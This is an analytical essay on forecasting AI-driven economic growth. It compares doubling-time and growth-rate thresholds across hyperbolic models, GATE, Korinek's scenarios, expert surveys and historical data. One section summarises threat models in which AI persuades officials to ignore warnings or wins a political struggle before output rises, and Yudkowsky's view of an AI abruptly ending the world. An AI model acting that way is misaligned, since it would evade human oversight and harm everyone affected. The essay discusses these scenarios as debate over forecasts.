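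With Roodman's estimate of B = 0.55, a four-year doubling comes well before a one-year doubling, because the doublings leading up to the one-year doubling take 4.6, 3.1, 2.1 and 1.5 years. A four-year doubling also comes first with Kremer's value of about 1, since the doubling just before the one-year doubling takes two years. At B = 2, the doublings take sixteen years, four years, one year and three months, and for any larger B a four-year doubling no longer comes first.

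For the eight-year and two-year doublings, the condition is that 2 × 2^B is at most 8, which again means B ≤ 2. The two tests agree because running a hyperbolic path at half speed turns a one-year doubling into a two-year one and a four-year doubling into an eight-year one, but leaves B unchanged.

Other paths do have a built-in unit of time, and on those paths the two tests can give different results. When the growth rate rises exponentially, the economy passes the four-and-one test if the growth rate takes at least 12.7 months to double. For the eight-and-two test, the minimum is twice as long, 25.3 months. An economy whose growth rate doubles every two years therefore passes the first test and narrowly fails the second.

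### A small, fast-growing AI sector

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it will barely affect total output until it is almost large enough to dominate the economy.

Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is AI output plus the output of everything else. AI output grows by a factor of k each year. To begin with, hold the rest of the economy constant at 1 and let x be AI output at the start of a year. Total output doubles during that year if

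1 + kx = 2(1 + x), so x = 1 / (k − 2).

When k is 2 or less, no value of x satisfies this equation, because total output can't double in a year if its fastest-growing part at most doubles and the rest grows more slowly. There is then no one-year doubling, so the test has no answer.

Suppose the rest of the economy produces a constant 1 and AI output grows by a factor of k each year. When k is above 2, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is x = 1/(k − 2), so total output is 1 + x, or (k − 1)/(k − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of k⁴, so total output was barely above 1. Total output has therefore doubled over those four years if (k − 1)/(k − 2) is at least about 2, which requires k to be at most about 3. (Counting the small amount of AI output four years earlier lowers the limit to 2.97.) At k = 3, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of the rest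 of the economy over four years, which roughly doubles total output, and then to 300% in the next year, which doubles it again.

If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, it adds about 13% over four years, and the limit becomes 3.2. The table uses this version. An economy passes each test if the multiple shown is at least 2.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output (k) | Years from 10% to 30% total growth | Multiple of output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Multiple of output over the eight years before the first two-year doubling |
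|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.4 | no one-year doubling | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | no one-year doubling | 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The eight-and-two test is much harder to pass in this economy, because k must be below 1.9. If AI output triples every year, it grows ninefold over two years, so a two-year doubling begins when AI is only 13% as large as the rest of the economy. Total output grew by about 12% in the year before that point, but by little more than 3% a year for most of the preceding eight years, so it rose by only about 40% over those eight years. For any k between 2 and 3.2, Christiano's first prediction comes true and his second doesn't, although he presents the second test as a natural extension of the first.

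The 10% and 30% growth thresholds can also be close together in time. Total growth over a year is 3% plus AI's share of output at the start of the year multiplied by (k − 1.03). If AI output triples each year (k = 3), total growth reaches 10% when AI has less than 4% of output and 30% when it has 14%. The rise from 10% to 30% takes 1.4 years in this case, 5.4 years if AI output grows by 50% a year, and 12 years on Roodman's hyperbola. An economy can therefore pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff and still go from 10% to 30% growth in less than a year and a half.

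The revenue of AI companies gives a rough idea of k today. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion and was growing at a rate that would multiply it by 7.5 in a year. The last two growth factors are above 3.2. But $105 billion is only about a thousandth of world output, and the test depends on how fast AI output grows once it is a substantial part of the economy. At k = 3, revenue would have to triple every year for six or seven more years before the first one-year doubling began.

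Christiano expects AI growth to slow by then. Part of the present pace comes from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to increase once companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. More AI labour also won't speed up research in proportion, because research also needs computers and experiments.

His other main reason is that people and AI systems complement each other, so they produce more together than they would separately. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) gives a formula that can represent this. It combines the old and new parts of an economy by raising the output of each to a power p, adding the results and taking the pth root. With p = 1, this is Christiano's simple sum. With p = 0.5, which makes the two parts moderately complementary, the limit on k for the four-and-one test rises from 3.2 to 6.6, because even a small AI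 sector then adds noticeably to total growth. One commenter on Christiano's reply thinks complementarity will be too low to matter, in which case the limit stays near 3.

One reason to expect a faster takeoff is that AI companies might use most of their AI systems for AI research, where comparatively few people work. AI progress would then accelerate once the systems could do the work of millions of people, long before they could do the work of billions. In this reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability is on outcomes close to the boundary, and he gives less than 10% to a truly sudden jump.

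### Erdil's simulations and a change of regime

Erdil's essay on Metaculus models a gradual switch from human-driven to AI-driven progress. AI output grows in proportion to a mixture of two quantities, human effort alone and human effort plus AI output, each raised to a power. As AI takes over more tasks, the weight shifts from the first quantity to the second. With B at 0.5, feedback becomes strong enough for hyperbolic growth once the second has two-thirds of the weight.

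Whether a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling in his simulations depends on how quickly the weight shifts and how human effort grows. He was surprised that an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling was consistently more likely. His final forecasts are 75% for eight before two and 50% for four before one. These are his judgments after running the simulations, not the fraction of runs in which each happened.

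On a single hyperbola the two probabilities would have to be equal, but a change of regime can make them differ. Suppose, for example, that output follows a hyperbolic path with B = 0.55 until AI suddenly makes it double within days. The first one-year doubling ends almost immediately after the jump, so it begins about a year before the jump. The four-year doubling is complete 8.6 years before the old path's asymptote, so the economy passes the four-and-one test only if the jump comes less than 7.6 years before that asymptote. The eight-year doubling is complete 17.2 years before the asymptote, and the two-year doubling begins two years before the jump. The economy therefore passes the eight-and-two test if the jump comes less than 15.2 years before the asymptote.

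A jump from below 12.7% annual growth fails both tests, and a jump from above 27% passes both. A jump from a rate in between passes the eight-before-two test but fails the four-before-one test. The eight-before-two test is easier to pass because the economy can complete an eight-year doubling before the new regime begins at a much lower growth rate than a four-year doubling requires.

This probably explains Erdil's result, since growth in his simulations also rises for some years before feedback takes over. It also explains why the model with a separate AI sector gives the opposite order. In that model, only the AI sector raises growth above 3%, so no earlier acceleration helps the economy complete an eight-year doubling.

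### The historical record

AI Impacts checked whether each past doubling of world output passed a general version of the test, in which output must finish doubling in 4n years or less before it starts a doubling that takes n years. It used the estimates of world output on Wikipedia, which come mostly from De Long's series.

It found two apparent violations. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The second case is less certain because there are few estimates, but a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years at the pace of growth before 10,000 BCE.

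The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third case. Output doubled in that time but hadn't doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1300. The case doesn't count because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, which supports Christiano's expectation that even very large accelerations have slower ones before them. The two violations coincide with the spread of farming. On a hyperbola, a sixfold reduction in doubling time, from 6,000 years to 1,000, would require B to be about 2.6.

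Hanson's model separates the same two transitions. The best fit for the switch from hunting to farming has p = 2.4, which makes it sharper than a simple sum would give. He suggests that farming replaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour. For the switch from farming to industry, p is only 0.094, which makes it very gradual, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. If AI relates to the rest of the economy as farming did to hunting, with p = 2.4, the limit on k for the four-and-one test falls to 2.2. If it relates to the rest as industry did to farming, almost any plausible k passes.

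Neither analysis shows which of these AI will resemble, and the evidence is thin. In Roodman's data, world output has doubled only about fifteen times since 10,000 BCE. Both violations also fall in the period with the least reliable estimates, when neighbouring data points can be a thousand years or more apart.

### If AI transforms the world before output shows it

The test could also fail if AI's most important effects come before any large rise in output. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people could lose control over AI while world growth is still normal. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, which may take years. An AI system that only has to win a political struggle, or persuade officials to ignore warnings about it, may need much less time. Governments might also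 keep the best AI for themselves instead of selling it.

The essay's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not clearly accelerate until the following two centuries. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. The author accepted that this weakened the example.

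Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated a more extreme version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI system abruptly ends the world. If the AI's own activity counts as output, the first one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it. Otherwise, neither doubling ever happens.

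He gives two main reasons. The first is that regulation limits growth more than a shortage of ideas does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would add little to output. The second is that a technology can have nearly all the components of its successor and almost none of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had a tenth of its transactions, and a nuclear pile just below the critical point behaves very differently from one just above it.

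Christiano replied that earlier systems will have been able to do almost anything the final system can do almost as well. If one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, another could have done so in a month several years before, and would have got there first. He expects AI to overtake people in each field when it is progressing about as fast as they are, and then to take around a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. In the model of a separate AI sector, that corresponds to a k of about 2, comfortably below the limit for the four-and-one test. He also doubts that regulation would block growth everywhere at once, since AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and semiconductors, and some countries would allow it.

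This reply is strongest where many companies compete to improve the same technology, because a large gain is then unlikely to go unnoticed for years. Yudkowsky answers that important inventions often come from a small group working on something its competitors have neglected, as the Wright brothers did.

Christiano thought it "very likely" that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth would look like the start of Christiano's scenario if it was clearly caused by AI and wasn't a recovery from a slump such as a pandemic. They found no comparable early sign for Yudkowsky's view, because it predicts ordinary growth until the end. Ordinary growth today is little help in choosing between the two views. An AI sector that makes up a thousandth of world output and triples every year adds only about 0.2 percentage points to world growth, less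 than growth usually changes from one year to the next.

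## How far the choice of threshold moves a forecast date

Lowering a milestone from 30% growth to 20% brings its date forward by about three years on a hyperbolic path with B = 0.55, and by about one year if the growth rate doubles every two years. A three-year shift is large for a forecast range of 2030 to 2034, but small for a range that covers three decades.

### A procedure for comparing two milestones

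Five steps convert a difference in wording into a difference in years and then into a difference in probability.

1. Put both milestones in the same terms. Decide whether they concern the world or one country, whether the rates are annual or continuous, and how long a window each measurement covers.
2. Choose one or more growth paths, and check that each starts from something like today's growth of 3%.
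3. Calculate the gap in years between the two crossings on each path.
4. Ask whether growth could level off between the two thresholds, and how likely that is.
5. Compare the gap with the spread of the forecast.

If growth is certain to pass both thresholds and always crosses the higher one d years after the lower, the probabilities of having crossed each by a given date differ by exactly the chance that growth crosses the higher threshold in the d years after that date. In those cases, growth has crossed only the lower threshold by the date in question. With a three-year gap, the difference is 15 percentage points if the forecaster puts 5% on each of those years, but only 1.5 points if she puts 0.5% on each.

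### The first year of 30% growth

In 2021, Davidson used Roodman's model to forecast the first year of 30% growth. The model gives a 10% chance of reaching that rate by 2034, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2065.

On Roodman's hyperbolic path, growth reaches 20% three years before it reaches 30%, and 10% twelve years before. Subtracting these gaps from the median date for 30% growth gives medians of about 2040 for 20% and 2031 for 10%. Three years is a tenth of the 31-year range, so someone who only wants to know roughly when growth will take off can ignore the difference between 20% and 30% a year, the two ends of Cotra's range for transformative AI.

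The difference matters more to someone who has to state a probability. The table spreads probability evenly between Davidson's three dates and moves it three or twelve years earlier.

| By the end of | 30% growth | 20% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 10% | 23% | 55% |
| 2040 | 37% | 50% | 66% |
| 2043 | 50% | 55% | 72% |
| 2055 | 72% | 77% | over 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 30% to 20% adds 13 percentage points to the probability of reaching it by 2034 or by 2040, but only about five to the probability for 2043 or 2055. The distribution has 40% of its probability in the nine years before the median and the next 40% in the 22 years after it, so a three-year shift changes the probability by more than twice as much before the median as after it. For 2034, the lower threshold more than doubles the probability. The choice of threshold therefore matters much more for a bet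 or a Metaculus question with a deadline in the 2030s than for one with a deadline in the 2050s.

The 10% threshold also allows an early check on the model, whereas someone tracking only the 30% threshold would have learned almost nothing from the last five years. Shifting the distribution by twelve years implies a chance of about 28% that world growth would have reached 10% by the end of 2026. Growth has not come close to 10%, and discarding the paths on which it reached that level by then moves the median for 30% growth from 2043 to roughly 2051, even before accounting for how far actual growth is below the model's curve.

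### Medians of different milestones

Subtracting the gap from the median works when every possible path has about the same gap. It can give a badly wrong date when the gaps differ, as in this example of three equally likely futures.

| Future | 10% growth | 30% growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and abrupt | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
| Gradual | 2045 | 2070 | 25 years |
| Late and abrupt | 2050 | 2053 | 3 years |
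| Median | 2045 | 2053 | 8 years |

The median dates for 10% and 30% growth are eight years apart, although none of the three futures has a gap close to eight years. The median date for 10% comes from the gradual future, while the median for 30% comes from the late and abrupt one, which overtakes it. The average dates, by contrast, are ten years apart, which is also the average of the three gaps, but an average date exists only if growth passes the threshold in every future.

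The three-year shift is only an approximation for Davidson's distribution because it comes from a smooth curve. With random shocks, an economy that reaches 30% growth unusually early has probably had a run of favourable shocks, which will also have taken it quickly from 20% to 30%. The early end of the distribution should therefore move by somewhat less than three years.

Forecasts from different groups are even harder to compare. If one group's median date for 10% growth is 2045 and another's for 30% growth is 2053, the eight-year gap does not show how fast either group expects growth to accelerate.

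### If growth levels off between the thresholds

The calculations so far assume that every path that reaches 20% growth goes on to reach 30%. In semi-endogenous models, growth can level off between the two. Suppose this happens on three in ten of the paths that reach 20%, and the timing otherwise follows Davidson's distribution. The chance of reaching 30% growth by any given date then falls to 70% of its previous value, while the chance of reaching 20% is unchanged.

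The median for 20% growth stays at 2040, but the median for 30% growth moves from 2043 to about 2055. The medians are now 15 years apart, although every economy that passes both thresholds still takes only three years to go from the first to the second. The chance of 30% growth by 2065 falls from 90% to 63%, while the chance of 20% growth by then is above 90%. As the deadline moves later, the difference between these probabilities settles at 30 percentage points, whereas it would shrink to zero if all the paths had the same gap between thresholds.

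If a forecaster thinks there is at least a 50% chance that growth will level off below 30%, their forecast has no median date for the 30% milestone. They might answer "never" or give the median date for the cases in which growth reaches 30%, and both answers would describe the same beliefs. Anyone comparing forecasts needs to know whether each median is conditional on reaching the threshold. A conditional date for 30% growth can look close to another forecaster's unconditional date for a lower threshold, even if the two disagree about whether 30% growth is possible.

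### Published paths that pass 30%

Several groups have published growth paths for an economy with advanced AI, so one can see which thresholds each path crosses. The fastest comes from the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which the research institute Epoch AI released in 2025. In GATE, the world invests in chips and AI research, uses the resulting AI systems to automate tasks, and reinvests part of the extra output. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest.

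In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world output grows by 23% in 2027 with the simulation's default settings. Growth has then passed the 10% and 20% thresholds but not 30%, and output has not yet doubled within four years. The simulation starts in 2025. Even if output grew by 3% in 2024 and by 23% in each of the next three years, it would reach only 1.92 times its level at the end of 2023 by the end of 2027. A four-year doubling could therefore come in 2028 at the earliest.

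Potlogea and Ho, who helped to develop the model, consider growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely. The simulation cannot be used to forecast dates because the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion value of the largest project announced at the time.

GATE is more useful for relating the thresholds to the share of economically useful tasks that AI can do. Growth exceeds 20% once that share reaches about 30%, but exceeds 30% only when it reaches 50–70%. The share therefore has to rise by 20–40 percentage points between the two thresholds. That takes four to eight years if it rises by 5 points a year, and two to four years if it rises by 10. A forecaster with a view on the speed of automation can use these figures to estimate the time between the thresholds without accepting any of GATE's dates.

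The gap grows when the model includes more obstacles. Potlogea and Ho added three: investors who don't know how far automation can go, AI companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can't move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it reaches 30% only around full automation. If AI becomes able to do another 10% of all tasks each year, growth takes about six years to rise from 12% to 30%. Such obstacles delay the 30% threshold much more than the 10% threshold, because the tasks that AI still can't do hold back an economy that has automated everything else.

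Other omissions could narrow or widen the gap. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), leaves out technological progress outside AI. Including it would make growth hyperbolic under many settings, and the planner's calculation breaks down when that makes future consumption infinite. But GATE also assumes software alone can replace workers in every task, although many would need robots, which take time to build.

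Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) gives a range for growth during automation instead of a path. The range is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or 6–60% a year. An economy at the bottom of this range crosses none of the growth thresholds in this comparison. At the top, output doubles every year and a half, so the economy crosses all of them except the one-year doubling. Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and aren't the institute's own forecasts.

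### Published paths that stop short of 20%

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach lower growth rates from assumptions that sound just as radical. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they rank human tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the limit on what machines can do rises exponentially. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task people can. One scenario reaches AGI in 20 years and a more aggressive one in five, the two ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Output grows by about 2% a year in their business-as-usual scenario, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

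Growth rises to about 18% a year in the 20-year scenario. In the five-year scenario, output doubles every four years, which is equivalent to growth of 18.9% a year, so the two rates are almost the same.

The model explains why. Once machines can do everything, an extra machine is as good as an extra worker, and output is proportional to the two combined. Growth then approaches a constant continuous rate:

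g = (A − ρ − δ) / η

A is annual output per unit of capital, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, ρ measures how impatient people are, and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption. The formula doesn't include the speed of automation, so automating all work fifteen years sooner brings the acceleration forward but leaves the ceiling unchanged.

That ceiling is just below two of the thresholds. An economy that grows by 18% a year doubles in 4.2 years, so it never completes a four-year doubling or reaches 20% growth. Taken literally, a difference of less than one percentage point puts the two scenarios on opposite sides of the four-year threshold. Both scenarios pass 10% growth, so on the 18% path a forecaster who uses a 10% threshold can give a date, while one who uses 20% has to say that growth never reaches it.

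Small changes to the parameters would reverse that answer. The ceiling rises from 18% to 20% if A − ρ − δ is a tenth larger, though reaching 30% requires an increase of almost three-fifths. Korinek and Suh also consider changes to the model itself. If the economy needs minerals or other inputs in fixed supply, growth eventually stagnates. If machines also automate the research that raises A, the ceiling can disappear and output can take off without limit. There is therefore little reason to expect growth to stop at exactly 18%, but the model shows that full automation alone doesn't guarantee 20%.

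*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to the start of 2030, which is before any ceiling becomes visible. Its scenarios vary how much work AI can help with, how widely people use it and how much time it saves. US growth over 2029 is 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2% without AI.

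These figures are changes in the logarithm of output, so they are continuous rates. The extreme scenario's 15.4% is equivalent to annual growth of 16.6%. The paper describes this pace as doubling income per person every five years if it lasted, but output would double in 4.5 years. Growth would therefore have to keep accelerating after 2029 for the economy to complete a four-year doubling.

The extreme scenario passes 10% growth in the second half of 2028, judging by its published assumptions about capability, adoption and time saved. It doesn't reach 20% by 2030, and whether it would later is unclear. AI in this model can take over only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and by 2030 it already performs nearly half of that work, so its share can only about double again. Further acceleration would have to come from larger gains on each task, or from robots, which the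 model leaves out.

The table collects the crossings. Where a path has no dates, it gives the share of tasks that AI can do.

| Path | Economy | Annual growth | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | World | 23% in 2027 | by 2027 | by 2027, at about 30% of tasks | at 50–70% of tasks |
| GATE with three obstacles | World | 12% at 40% of tasks | before 40% of tasks | between 40% and 100% of tasks | near 100% of tasks |
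| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 20 years | Rich country | about 18% | yes | never | never |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 5 years | Rich country | about 18.9% | yes | never | never |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | US | 16.6% in 2029 | late 2028 | not by 2030 | not by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | US | 5.5% in 2029 | not by 2030 | not by 2030 | not by 2030 |

Whether a threshold applies to US or world output matters as much as the threshold itself. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it grew by 16.6%, as in the extreme scenario, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, the world economy would grow by only about 6%. US growth would then be well past a 10% threshold in a year when GWP growth fell short of it. For world growth to reach 10% with other countries still growing by 3%, the US would have to grow by about 31%.

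None of these paths has a probability attached. Korinek and colleagues decline to assign any to theirs, and the GATE results show only what follows from the settings. The procedure can therefore take its gap and ceiling from these paths, but the spread of the forecast has to come from another source.

### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed recent forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey collected answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

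Respondents forecast US economic growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They made one set of forecasts based on everything they expected, and others assuming that AI would make slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

Without any assumption about AI, the median forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year in every group. Forecasts for the late 2040s were between 2.5% and 3.0%. Assuming rapid AI progress raised the forecasts, but they remained far below the thresholds.

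| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, no assumption about AI | Growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | 80% range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the top of the AI experts' range is below 10%. Growth of 10%, 20% or 30% is therefore in the outer tail of the typical respondent's forecast for a scenario that is itself unlikely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, reports that several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Others pointed to shortages of power and chips, and to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity.

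The forecasts are five-year averages, though, which lag behind accelerating growth. On a hyperbolic path with B = 0.55, an average of 9.3% means the economy grew by 10.3% in the last of the five years, so the top of the AI experts' range just reaches a one-year threshold of 10%. The economists' 7.0% becomes 7.6%, which is still below the threshold.

The same conversion brings the survey closer to the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 16.6% in 2029, but it accelerates so late that it averages only about 6.4% a year over 2025–2029. For the same period, the AI experts' median under rapid progress was 3.7% and their 90th percentile was 6.5%, so the extreme scenario is just inside their 80% range. It is outside the economists' range, which ends at 5.5%. Most of the apparent gap between 16.6% and 3.7% comes from comparing a single year with an average, but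 some disagreement remains, since the survey's rapid scenario describes more capable AI than the Anthropic Institute's extreme one.

The Anthropic Institute also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then used the model to calculate growth from the answers. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2029, and a quarter of respondents' answers implied about 10% or more. When the other survey asked the public to forecast growth directly, the result was 2.4%. Part of the difference again comes from the time window. A path much like the substantial scenario, which ends with growth of 5.4%, averages about 3.3% over 2025–2029.

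We can't tell from the economists' answers how much the choice between 10% and 20% would matter to them, because the survey recorded only the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. A normal curve drawn through the median economist's answers for 2045–2049 under rapid progress gives a chance of about 0.9% that average growth exceeds 10%, and less than one in a billion that it exceeds 20%. The second number is absurdly low, because using a thin-tailed curve assumes that 20% growth would be an extreme version of ordinary fluctuations, when it would come from a feedback loop that most respondents don't expect. If the loop did start, growth would be quite likely to pass 20% soon after passing 10%.

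Karger and colleagues also combined the respondents' individual distributions, which preserves the views of outliers, but they still capped growth forecasts at 10%. The AI experts' 90th percentile reached that cap under rapid progress, and some experts had predicted growth well above it. The survey therefore shows that most respondents consider all three thresholds unlikely, but not how much less likely they consider the higher ones.

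The forecasts may be somewhat too low. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that showing respondents charts of past growth while they answered may have anchored them. Beliefs about AI were also changing while the survey ran. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its growth forecasts were much the same.

Among economists, disagreement about how fast AI will progress explains only 0.3% of the total variance in growth forecasts for 2025–2029, while disagreement about growth at a given level of progress explains 16%. The rest is mostly each economist's own uncertainty. In terms of the procedure, they disagree mainly about which path the economy would follow and whether it has a ceiling, so news about AI capabilities alone is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

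### A threshold based on productivity

Some economists use a much lower threshold for transformative AI. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal define it as AI that produces a sustained rise in total factor productivity (TFP, also called multifactor productivity) growth to at least three to five times its historical average. US TFP has grown by about 1% a year since the Second World War, so the definition requires 3–5% a year.

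To compare a TFP growth threshold with the other milestones, we have to convert it into output growth. In the Anthropic Institute's model without AI, TFP growth of 1% goes with output growth of 2%. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so capital grows too, and output per worker grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's 60% share of income, or 1.67%. Growth in the labour force adds the other 0.33 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, TFP growth of 3% goes with annual output growth of about 5.5%, and TFP growth of 5% with about 9.1%.

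The result would be similar if "productivity" meant output per hour of work instead. US labour productivity has recently grown by 1.9% a year. Three to five times that rate, plus the same labour force growth as before, gives output growth of roughly 6–10%.

Even the strictest version of this definition is therefore easier to meet than a 10% growth threshold. The next table shows how long before reaching 30% growth an economy meets each threshold.

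| Milestone | Annual output growth | Years before 30% growth, hyperbolic path (B = 0.55) | Years before 30% growth if the growth rate doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times normal TFP growth | 5.5% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Five times normal TFP growth | 9.1% | 14 | 3.2 |
| 10% growth | 10% | 12 | 2.9 |
| 20% growth | 20% | 3 | 1.1 |

On the slower path, a hyperbolic curve that starts from 3% growth in 2026, growth reaches 5.5% in about 2053, 9.1% in about 2067 and 30% in 2081. The two ends of the definition, 5.5% and 9.1%, are about 13 years apart, which is longer than growth takes to rise from 10% to 30%. Three people who each used one of these thresholds could agree on the entire growth path and still give dates for "transformative AI" that span 28 years.

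Subtracting 27 years from Davidson's median of 2043 gives 2016, five years before he made the forecast. Roodman's curve starts too far above actual growth to date a threshold this low, as the check in the second step of the procedure would show. The date of a lower threshold depends more on how accurately the curve matches today's growth.

Requiring growth to be "sustained" delays the milestone a little. If "sustained" means averaged over five years, the average reaches 3% about two and a half years after TFP growth itself does.

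The productivity definition also divides the published scenarios differently. TFP growth in 2029 is 1.2% in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario, 2.3% in the substantial one and 7.3% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario meets the definition at both ends of its range if the higher growth lasts, but it falls short of 20% output growth. In the other survey, the economists' median forecast for TFP growth under rapid progress was 2.0% for 2025–2029 and 2.5% for 2045–2049. Their forecasts imply that even AI that surpasses people at most tasks would not be transformative by this definition.

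The extreme scenario's published assumptions imply that TFP growth passes 3% early in 2028, output growth then passes 10%, and TFP growth passes 5% around the start of 2029. These three milestones fall within about a year of each other, compared with up to 15 years on the hyperbolic path.
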